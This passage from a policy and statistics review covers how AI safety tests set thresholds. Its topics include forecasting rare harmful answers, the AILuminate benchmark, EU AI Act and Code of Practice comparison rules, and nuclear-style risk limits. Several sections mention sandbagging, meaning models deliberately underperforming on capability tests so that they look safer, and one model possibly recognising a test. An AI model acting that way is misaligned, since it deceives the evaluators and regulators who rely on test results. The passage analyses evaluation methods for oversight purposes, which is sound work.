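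The method also covers non-inferiority tests in which two models answer the same questions. Models often fail on the same difficult questions, and those shared failures cancel out when the tester subtracts one model's rate from the other's, so using one set of questions can take less data than giving each model a separate set. But the theory requires many independent groups and excludes rates of exactly 0% or 100%, so it doesn't apply to the clean test.

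### Forecasting failures from near misses

Even 10,000 independent questions are few compared with the billions that a popular model answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures across far more questions than they had tested. Most of them worked at Anthropic, whose models they used.

A model's answers are partly random, so a question that gets a refusal may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the question's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by asking the question many times or, with less computation, by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. Even when a test produces no harmful answers, these estimates can show that some questions came closer than others to getting one.

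The next step is to see how the riskiest question gets worse as the number of questions grows. Write $Q(n)$ for the elicitation probability that only one question in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large $n$, it roughly follows

$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest questions in the test. For example, suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. In powers of ten, the chance has gone from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest question in 10,000 has a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60.

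To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write questions asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They treated small sets of these questions as the test and much larger sets as the imagined deployment. When they forecast the risk for 90,000 questions from 900, 86% of the forecasts for this kind of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest question were that close, and 34% were too low.

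A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough for a warning. A developer who learns that a dangerous answer is likely after release can fix the problem before releasing the model. Such a forecast is less suitable for an acceptance criterion, because a predicted rate of one in 10,000 could really be one in 1,000. The forecasts also depend heavily on the ten riskiest questions, so a different test set could give a different result.

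The main limitation is that Jones and colleagues assume the test questions and the later ones come from the same source, and that attackers don't adjust their questions after a refusal. Real attackers do adjust, so the method reduces the problem of scale but doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar questions. A developer can improve the match by sampling questions from a trial release, as the paper suggests, but people may ask different things later.

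### A safety grade

MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, grades chatbots for buyers, who usually want something simpler than a forecast. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes MLCommons's first full safety benchmark, which sends a chatbot written requests in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and bad medical advice. A set of specialised language models checks each answer against the benchmark's rules, and people review a small share of those judgements. The benchmark then gives the system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard.

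This design addresses some problems in the experiments above. Shared rules stop each developer from choosing a convenient definition of harm. MLCommons publishes practice questions but keeps others hidden, which makes it harder to train a model to pass. The separate grades help buyers see whether a good overall result masks a weakness in one category.

The automatic scoring limits how low a harm rate such a benchmark can measure. If the scoring models catch every harmful answer but wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, a chatbot with a true harm rate of 0.1% will appear to have a rate of 1.1%. In Gringras's study, two language models disagreed about roughly 5% of the answers they both scored, far above the 0.03% upper bound on the harm rate given by 10,000 questions with no harmful answers. Testers can correct most false alarms by having people review every flagged answer. Finding missed harms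 takes more work, because people must also read a large random sample of the answers that the scoring models approved.

MLCommons' grading method also uses a reference system, so it again assumes that the comparator is stable. Buyers can compare this year's grades with last year's if the reference stays the same, but a chatbot's grade could fall without any change in its behaviour if MLCommons replaced the reference with a safer one.

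Ghosh and colleagues say that no evaluation can guarantee safety and that the results apply only to the hazards and uses tested. The first version covered text in American English and gave each chatbot one request at a time, so it could not detect harm that develops over a long conversation. It also tested products only as chatbots, so even a top grade does not cover tools a company adds later.

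## 2024 to 2026: European rules that ask for thresholds and comparisons

The MLCommons test is voluntary, but in the European Union, developers of some AI products will soon be legally required to test them against thresholds. Developers of the largest general-purpose models can already skip certain checks by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one. The first rule looks like a failure-rate limit and the second like a non-inferiority test, but the legislators and experts who wrote them did not specify the numbers.

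### Article 9(8)

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens CVs, grades exams, rates borrowers' credit or controls part of a medical device or a power grid. Article 9(8) requires developers to test such systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit their intended purpose.

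"Prior defined" stops a developer from adjusting the threshold to fit the results, though a threshold set in advance can still be bad, as in the ximelagatran trial. "Probabilistic" is harder to interpret, and the Act doesn't define it. Suppose a developer sells a program that warns grid operators of dangerous faults, and sets the threshold at 90% of faults detected. In a test with 100 faults, a program that really detects 88% would still have about a one-in-three chance of detecting at least 90 and passing.

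If the developer instead had to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%, the 88% program would hardly ever pass. A program that detects 93% of faults would have to be tested on roughly 560 faults to have an 80% chance of passing. Both versions of the test seem to fit the wording of Article 9(8), although the second is much stricter.

Article 9(5) also requires any risk left after the developer has taken precautions to be acceptable. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann observes that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. He expects standards bodies and regulators to work out metrics and acceptable levels over time.

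### Standards without thresholds

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee in 2021. At the European Commission's request, the committee is writing harmonised standards, which the Commission's *General FAQ* describes as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. The Council of the EU's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act* (2025) lists risk management, quality management, trustworthiness and cybersecurity among the standards' subjects.

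Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a developer who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. This presumption of conformity would give a threshold in a cited standard a lot of legal weight.

CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from May 2026, is the obvious place for a threshold, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels" and requires developers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk. The legislators left the thresholds to the standards bodies, which now propose to leave them to the developers. A company that follows this draft would have to explain how it chose its threshold, which is better than nothing, but two companies could choose very different thresholds for the same kind of product.

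The draft may still change. Germany's consultation on it ran until 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (DIN, 2026). However, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for AI standards that lets them skip the final vote after a favourable consultation and hold the comments for the next edition. If they use it here, objections about missing thresholds could go unanswered for years.

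The Commission has cited one AI standard so far, EN 18286, which covers quality management. Voting on it closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. A quality management standard governs how a company organises its work, so it is unlikely to set limits on how often a product may fail.

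Outsiders have also found the process hard to follow. On 27 November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the drafting more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If these committees end up choosing acceptable error rates, they will be making political as well as technical decisions.

### What the EU postponed

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing parts of the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Article 9(8) was due to apply to most high-risk systems from the same day. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force a week earlier, postponed it, citing late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

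| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit, exams and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A hiring program that goes on sale before 2 December 2027 will be subject to the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Without such a change, the company can keep selling copies of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

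This arrangement comes from product law, where a type of lift or pump stays the same for years, and it suits software less well. If a developer retrains a hiring model every month, it is unclear under the regulation whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. A developer might also put off a useful fix because it would bring the whole product under the Act.

### Process for everyone, thresholds by sector

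A single threshold for every kind of AI would be too strict for some products and too lax for others, which is a good argument for keeping thresholds out of the general standards. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that a rate of missed cases that would be acceptable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose two layers of standards. General standards would specify how to look for hazards, which families of tests to run, how to report confidence intervals, and what to record. Standards for each sector would add numerical thresholds. A clinical standard could set a minimum sensitivity and specificity for a program that sorts patients by urgency, and a rail standard could use the same family of tests with quite different limits. If nobody knows the right threshold yet, they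 suggest releasing the product in stages and watching for early signs of harm.

Experience with the older tests supports this division. Aircraft engineers and drug regulators derived their thresholds from facts about their own fields, and the 80% figure caused problems when fairness toolkits applied it outside hiring.

But somebody has to write the second layer. Medical devices already have regulators, trials and a tradition of setting margins. The European Parliament and Council also want the Commission to order standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of existing product-safety laws. That request doesn't cover hiring, credit scoring or exam grading, which are high-risk because the Act lists them, not because a product-safety law covers them. Developers of those systems may have only the general standards to follow, and so would have to set their own thresholds.

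Setting thresholds is even harder for general-purpose uses. A chatbot that answers both legal and medical questions belongs to no single sector, so no sector committee will set an acceptable error rate for it. The Act closes part of this gap by giving an employer who adapts a general chatbot to screen applicants the duties of a high-risk system's developer, including Article 9(8). But that employer probably knows much less about the model than the company that trained it, and would still have to come up with the threshold itself.

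### The Code's acceptance criteria

The companies that train the largest models have separate duties. If training a model took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. In July 2025 the Commission published *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, in which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out voluntary commitments for meeting these duties. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance, and it doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

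Each developer who signs the Code must specify acceptance criteria for every systemic risk it identifies. It must always include four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these four, the developer must define tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A tier might begin where a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.

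The developer must then explain why staying within its criteria makes the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin for problems such as tests that underestimate the model or safeguards that users get around. The tiers must be measurable, but the developer picks the measurement and the cutoff. It may express its risk estimate in words such as "moderate". Researchers have proposed numerical limits for some of these risks, but the Code includes none.

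This was probably the most that developers would have signed in 2025, and a number without evidence could have done harm by looking too certain. The drawback is that two developers could test identical models in good faith and reach opposite verdicts.

### The safe reference model

Full assessment takes a lot of work, so Appendix 2 of the Code allows a shortcut for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting say they expected only 5 to 15 companies to have these duties. They cite estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years. Most of those would be weaker than the leading models, so a shortcut for them makes sense.

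The developer first needs a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions:

1. Either it went on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment, its developer has found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has received the report.
2. The developer of the new model knows enough about the reference's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For anyone else's, the company needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces).
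3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The second condition rules out most rivals' products, so a company can't defend its new model by comparing it with a competitor's chatbot that it has only used through a website.

### The new model

The new model must meet three conditions of its own. The developer applies them separately to each risk, so a model can count as similarly safe for manipulation but not for cyberattacks.

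1. After looking for risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause this kind of harm.
2. On every relevant "light-weight" benchmark, for both general abilities and abilities specific to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
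3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has increased.

For the second and third conditions, the developer must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information. Comparisons are between single versions, so a result for a plain chatbot doesn't cover a version of the same model with more tools. This rule is sensible given how much scaffolds changed the results in Gringras's experiments.

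A model that qualifies escapes several duties:

- The developer doesn't need independent outside experts to evaluate the model for that risk before release.
- It doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards, which would otherwise include the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.
- It can skip the six-monthly updates to its report on its most capable models, provided the model qualifies for every identified risk.
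- It doesn't have to publish a summary of that report. If all its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its general safety policy either.

The developer must still identify risks, run its own evaluations, watch for serious incidents and send the AI Office a report justifying the claim of similar safety. The main thing it can skip is checks by outsiders, who are the people most likely to notice if it has misjudged the comparison, so such a mistake tends to go undetected.

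### Comparison with a drug trial

The second condition for the new model is close to a non-inferiority test, but the details differ a good deal:

| | Non-inferiority drug trial | "Similarly safe or safer" |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | A drug whose effect earlier trials measured | A fully assessed model, or one on sale before the Code |
| Outcome | What happens to patients | Scores on tests of ability |
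| Margin | A number, fixed in advance | "Negligible", with no number |
| Confidence level | Usually 95% | None given |
| Measurements to pass | Usually one main outcome | Every relevant benchmark |

The missing numbers matter because developers could read "within a negligible margin of error" in at least two ways. A strict developer would look for evidence that any real increase is negligible, while a relaxed one would accept any increase too small to be statistically significant.

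Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions. The reference model can answer 60% of questions of this kind, and the new model can answer 66%. Under the relaxed reading, the developer would find no significant difference about three times in four, and the new model would pass despite being more capable.

Under the strict reading with a margin of two points, the upper end of the 95% interval for the increase must be below two points. With 200 questions, even a model as capable as the reference would pass only about 6% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take around 9,400 questions for each model, or somewhat fewer if both answered the same ones, which is a lot for a light-weight benchmark.

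The required safety margin supports the strict reading, since it makes uncertainty count against the developer. The Code also gives large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power as examples of ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but a developer could meet the general requirement in other ways.

### Capability instead of harm

The Code's benchmarks measure a model's ability to do harm, whereas drug investigators count actual harms such as strokes and deaths. A model's ability only partly determines how much harm it does. For example, two models with the same knowledge of biology could differ greatly in how often they refuse dangerous requests.

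Measuring ability is still useful because a model that can't help with a weapon won't help with one even if a user removes its safeguards. It also avoids the large samples needed to measure rare events, since a few hundred questions are enough to measure a score of 60%.

The third condition is meant to cover safeguards and tendencies, but it applies only to *known* differences, and a developer who hasn't compared how two models behave under attack won't know of any. Elsewhere the Code requires developers to test safeguards, including under attack, which limits the problem as long as they compare the results.

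Poor testing also makes it easier for a model to stay under a capability limit. If evaluators give the new model bad instructions or too little time, it scores lower and looks safer, much as careless measurement can help a drug pass a non-inferiority trial. A model that deliberately underperforms would also look safer. The Code requires evaluators to minimise both problems during a full assessment, for example by matching the skill of the people who might misuse the model. A quick benchmark is unlikely to meet that standard.

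### Ten benchmarks at once

The new model must pass on every relevant benchmark, which makes the test stricter than it first appears. Suppose there are ten benchmarks with independent errors, and a truly equivalent model has a 90% chance of passing each one. Its chance of passing all ten is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

So the developer of an equally safe model would lose the shortcut about two times in three. With no tolerance, an equivalent model would have about a 50% chance of passing each benchmark and would pass all ten about once in a thousand attempts. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on how large a difference counts as "negligible". To pass all ten 90% of the time, an equivalent model would need about a 99% chance of passing each one.

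Results on real benchmarks are correlated, because a model that reasons well tends to do well on many of them. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the chance of passing all ten would be 90%. The true figure would lie between 35% and 90%, and a developer could estimate it by running all ten repeatedly on one unchanged model.

The same strictness helps to catch a more dangerous model, but mainly when the model has improved at everything. Under the relaxed reading, with ten independent benchmarks of 200 questions each, a model that is six points more capable on all ten would pass only about 7% of the time. If it has improved on just one, such as the test of knowledge about viruses, it would pass about 61% of the time, not far below the 78% for a truly equivalent model. The rule needs to detect a rise in one dangerous skill, so the benchmarks for that skill ought to be much larger than the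 rest.

Developers can also make the test easier by running fewer benchmarks. They have to use all the relevant ones, but the Code doesn't list them.

### Five small steps

A chain of such comparisons can produce reference drift. Suppose model A answers 40% of questions on a test of dangerous biology, and its developer treats a two-point increase as minor. Model B scores 42%, C scores 44%, and so on to F at 50%. If the developer compares each model with the one before, all five updates qualify as similarly safe, even though F is ten points worse than A.

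The Code requires a reference model to have completed the full assessment. This stops the drift only if B, which skipped the outside evaluation because it resembled A, does not count as having "completed" the assessment.

The better argument is that B has not been through the full process. If a reference model loses its status, Appendix 2 requires developers to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process for any model that relied on it, which implies that B's assessment was incomplete. Signatories are also expected to interpret the Code's commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk. On this stricter reading, C must be compared with A, and its four-point increase exceeds the two-point allowance, so the drift stops after one step. But a developer could argue that B has been through the full process, because the Code requires it before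 any model goes on the market and B met every requirement that applied to it. B could then be the reference for C, and C for D. It would be safer for the AI Office to confirm the stricter reading in writing.

Even if B can serve as a reference, the developer's own tiers are a second safeguard, because every model must stay within the acceptance criteria, whichever model it resembles. If the developer has set a tier at 45% on the biology test, D reaches it with 46%, and the developer can no longer rely on the comparison alone. If the tier starts at 60%, F is still below it. A fixed limit is the standard way to prevent drift, but here the developer sets the limit and can revise it if it records and explains the change.

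A full assessment of every model wouldn't prevent the ten-point increase from 40% either. It would show only that each model met the developer's criteria when the developer assessed it, but outside evaluators would have had a chance to examine each step.

### Models from before the Code

A model that was on the market before July 2025 can be a reference without a full assessment under the Code. The most advanced models at that time included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI could therefore use o3 as a reference, provided it had no other reasonable grounds to think o3's risks were unacceptable.

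One advantage of an old model as a comparator is that it stays the same. If OpenAI compared every new small model with o3, the differences couldn't accumulate from one model to the next. But the Code never required anyone to assess o3. A whole line of products could reach the market without outside evaluation because each one resembled o3.

The exception matters less as models improve. A leading model of late 2026 is far more capable than o3, so it can't qualify by comparison with it. Smaller and cheaper models can, and a year or more of widespread use is some evidence that o3 is safe. That evidence is stronger for common harms than for rare catastrophes, and it may go out of date. Criminals might find new tools or new ways past safeguards that let them make better use of a model of o3's ability. The constancy assumption would then fail, as it can with an old drug.

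If a reference loses its status for such a reason, developers have six months to find another or complete the duties they skipped. Meanwhile, the newer models can stay on sale under the lighter rules.

The Code makes one more comparison, between a developer's model and the models anyone can download. The developer need not follow the Code's security commitments for a model that is less capable than at least one of these. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free, so theft adds almost no risk. But the best downloadable model will keep improving, whether or not anyone has found it safe, and each improvement exempts more models from the security commitments.

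## 2024 to 2026: numerical risk limits for the most capable models

The EU's Code of Practice lets each developer choose its own limits on catastrophic risk. Some researchers would prefer a common numerical limit on harm, like those that nuclear and aviation regulators have. A test score would then be one input to a calculation that estimates harm in deaths or dollars per year.

### Faults per year

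Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, or ONR, limits the radiation dose that an accident could give to any one person. The limit depends on how often engineers expect the fault that starts the accident. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) contains the targets, in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of radiation dose:

| Expected frequency of the initial fault | Dose limit on site | Dose limit off site |
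|---|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
| Between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years | 200 mSv | 10 mSv |
| Less than once in 10,000 years | 500 mSv | 100 mSv |

The frequencies are per year, whereas the aviation limit of one in a billion is per flight hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a number copied from one field to the other without conversion will be wrong by that factor.

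These doses are upper levels. ONR also has a much lower objective, 0.1 mSv for people on site, and operators must keep reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable even below the upper level. Like the FAA, ONR does not rely on the numbers alone. A draft revision of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* describes the principles as "not sufficient on their own" to serve as design standards.

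Britain set its tolerable levels of nuclear risk through a public process. After an inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that the government's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE published them in 1988 and revised them in 1992.

### What engineers know about a reactor

Such a limit is useful only if someone can calculate whether a plant meets it. Suppose a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 10,000 demands. If the two failures are independent, the core overheats by this route once in ten million years. Engineers can estimate the first figure from the records of many plants and the second by testing pumps and valves.

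The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to do this on a large scale for a whole plant, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). EDF Energy later compared the calculated risks of a new reactor design, the UK EPR, with the British targets. It also listed what the calculation still left out, including some sources of radioactivity, and planned to update the calculation as the design became more detailed.

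The method worked because engineers could list the ways a reactor might fail, had data on its parts, and knew the design would stay much the same for decades. None of this is true of a leading AI model. Jackson and colleagues point out that language models work in open-ended settings, can fail in ways that hide the error, and reach their answers by a process nobody can fully inspect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that what a model can do also depends on its instructions and tools. A developer may also replace a model within months. In cases of misuse, the danger also comes from people who change their methods when one fails.

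### A limit for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to calculate such a limit anyway. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research, and its analysis of cyberattacks comes closest to a limit on harm. Its method has five steps.

1. Choose scenarios. They list ten kinds of attack, from phishing by unskilled criminals to strategic attacks on whole countries.
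2. Estimate the harm without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. (Victims reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, which is best read as a lower bound.) They divide the $500 billion among the ten kinds of attack.
3. Choose an indicator, a test score that stands for the dangerous ability. They reject tests on which leading models already score close to the maximum, and choose a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to conquer. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed all 32 in six runs out of ten.
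4. Estimate the harm that AI adds. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of extra attempts by the chance that each succeeds and the cost of a success.
5. Compare the total with a benchmark, for which they use $1 billion a year.

Take ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, or $100 billion in all. They assume that a model like Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed, as in the simulated network:

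$$5{,}000 \times 0.60 \times \$4 \text{ million} = \$12 \text{ billion}$$

The ten calculations together give $67.9 billion of added harm a year if anyone can use the model through a public service:

| Kind of attack | Harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.00 billion |
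| Elite attacks on hardened targets, suppliers and infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.90 billion |

To reduce added harm from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut dangerous use to about 1.5% of its level under open public access. That figure would be 7.4% if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, and 0.74% if it costs $1 trillion. The researchers estimate that ordinary safety filters would still leave $39.3 billion of added harm, while restricting the model to vetted customers would leave $0.32 billion. These two estimates rest on the researchers' own guesses about how well safeguards work. The researchers present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check.

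### What the answer depends on

The indicator has little influence on the result. Even if a model never completed the simulated network, the estimated added harm would be $49.9 billion, almost 50 times the benchmark, because most of the harm comes from simple attacks that the network doesn't test. The estimate for those attacks is based on assumptions, such as a 20% rise in phishing attempts, for which the paper has no measurements.

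Even the 60% is doubtful, because the paper also estimates the chance of taking over a company's network by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of the attack, as a reactor engineer would, and gets 8.4%. Using that figure would cut the added harm at large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the sevenfold gap but don't resolve it.

Other choices could make the estimate too high or too low. The calculation ignores the use of AI for defence, which could offset much of the harm from simple attacks. But it also leaves out any help AI gives with attacks that would have happened anyway. If the 80 million existing phishing attempts succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, that alone would add $16 billion to the estimated harm.

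The conclusion that damage from public access exceeds $1 billion holds under most of these changes, if one accepts that AI noticeably increases simple attacks. But the $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law, SB 53, which uses that amount of damage from a single incident to help define a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a year of damage from mostly small crimes, so they treat it only as a rough reference.

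The paper therefore proposes a trigger that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model can complete the simulated network at all with a fixed amount of computing. The amount has to be fixed because models do better with more, and researchers have found no point at which the gains stop. To avoid relying on one lucky run, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval it specifies, a single success is always enough. For example, one completion in ten runs gives a lower end of 0.25%.

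Failure to complete the network is weak evidence too. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all ten runs, and the paper lists its success rate as below 5%. By the zero-failure bound, ten failures show only that the rate is below 26%, and it would take 59 consecutive failures to show that it is below 5%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would avoid the trigger in 60% of ten-run tests, so a common trigger would need to specify many more runs.

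### Why biology has no limit

Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number for biological weapons. Researchers can check a cybercrime model against breach reports and lists of known software flaws, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Experts can only estimate how often people try, how often they succeed, and how many people a successful attack would harm, and nobody can check those estimates against past attacks.

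There is also no good indicator of the risk. An attacker would have to complete several stages, some requiring mainly information and others requiring materials and practical laboratory skill. Language models help most with information, and the tests mostly measure that kind of help. If a group would already succeed at planning 80% of the time, perfect planning advice would multiply its overall chance of success by at most 1.25. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52% and experts about 22%, but this doesn't establish that a novice with a model could do the laboratory work.

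Trials that compare people with and without a model measure more directly how much the model helps. In Anthropic's trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Both ratios were below the company's warning level of 2. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported no confidence intervals, so all of these differences could be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have recognised the test and underperformed. An earlier RAND trial found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model, but, as in the Kenyan clinics, that is not evidence that the model made no difference.

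Anterola and colleagues say that expert estimates of how much AI helps at the practical stages would fill the gap, if made by a method that all companies accept. They also warn that laboratory automation and biological design software are already weakening the practical barriers, so today's reassurance may not last.

### "Good, not perfect"

Other researchers recommend setting thresholds without waiting for better evidence. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks, unless reduced, would be "intolerable". Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise companies and governments on how to set them. They ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are scarce.

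Their idea of intolerable risk includes catastrophe from a single attack, but also large-scale discrimination, economic disruption, deception by models and a gradual "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". They worry that a focus on weapons distracts from harms that existing models already cause. They recommend setting thresholds with a safety margin, estimating both the likelihood and the severity of each harm, and involving people outside the companies.

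Raman and colleagues are also less confident that risk estimates can produce a precise limit, because they expect a very wide range of plausible values for rare or unprecedented events. Ability is easier to measure, but they consider it an imperfect stand-in for risk. For biology, they seem to favour setting a cautious threshold now and revising it later. That is safer than having no threshold, but without a number it is hard to tell how large the safety margin is. They also want developers to distinguish "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk by comparison with "appropriate base cases", so the classification depends heavily on which base case a developer considers appropriate.

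### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, as opposed to its total risk. The $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues calculate is marginal to a world without AI. Their figures for weaker models make it possible to change the baseline and keep everything else the same:

| Baseline | Yearly harm that a model like Mythos Preview adds |
|---|---|
| No AI | $67.9 billion |
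| A model that never completes the simulated network | $18.0 billion |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed it in two runs out of ten | $12.0 billion |
| An equally capable model already on sale | $0 |

With the last baseline, the model would pass any limit, however dangerous both models were.

There is a good argument for comparing a model with what is already available, because keeping a second tool off the market prevents little harm if criminals can already use an equally good one. But the comparison does not show that the first tool was acceptable. A nuclear regulator would not let one plant exceed its dose limit because a neighbouring plant had done so. Two companies preparing to release equally capable models could also each use the other as an excuse.

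Using other AI models as the baseline also allows reference drift. If the limit were $1 billion of added harm a year and five companies in turn each added $0.9 billion to the previous level, all five would meet the limit, but annual harm would rise by $4.5 billion. A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI's main threshold for biological weapons compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

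Fixing the baseline doesn't settle who is responsible for the total. Five developers might each contribute to the same $67.9 billion, and none controls what the others release. A limit on the total would need a regulator able to divide it among developers, as Concorde's regulators divided the target accident rate among failure conditions.

### Borrowed vocabulary

Companies have also borrowed terms from nuclear and aviation safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that these terms suggest a rigour that is missing. Their paper is mainly about military uses of AI, but much of its argument applies more widely.

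One of Khlaaf and Myers West's examples is the safety case, which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers make that argument against a definition of "acceptably safe" that somebody else has already set. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to set the definition as well. They also contrast the companies' vague claims with safety integrity levels, an engineering scale on which equipment at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" cannot be checked in the same way. If officials assume that AI companies mean the same thing by "safety case" as engineers do, they may approve systems with only "a veneer of safety".

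Their other objection concerns who decides which risks are acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year, roughly the everyday risk that people already accept. He also thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate risks and society should decide which ones to accept. The companies' thresholds don't meet this democratic standard, and neither does the $1 billion benchmark, since no public body has agreed to accept that much harm from AI each year.

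Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that names no acceptable level of risk still has one, hidden in its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can't easily examine it. Outsiders can challenge a published level, and they will notice if the company later relaxes it. The researchers scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

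Anthropic's experience with its own wording supports the reply. One of its thresholds covers models that could "significantly help" experts to create new biological or chemical weapons. In April 2026, the company wrote that, taken at face value, "many models already" do this, but it called that a very literal reading and concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, had not crossed the threshold. Outsiders had no way to show that either reading was wrong, but anyone can see that the $67.9 billion barely depends on the network test, because Anterola and colleagues published every step. The reply is convincing for numbers published with their calculations, but the criticism would fully apply to a company that announced only "$1 billion".

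### What companies use instead

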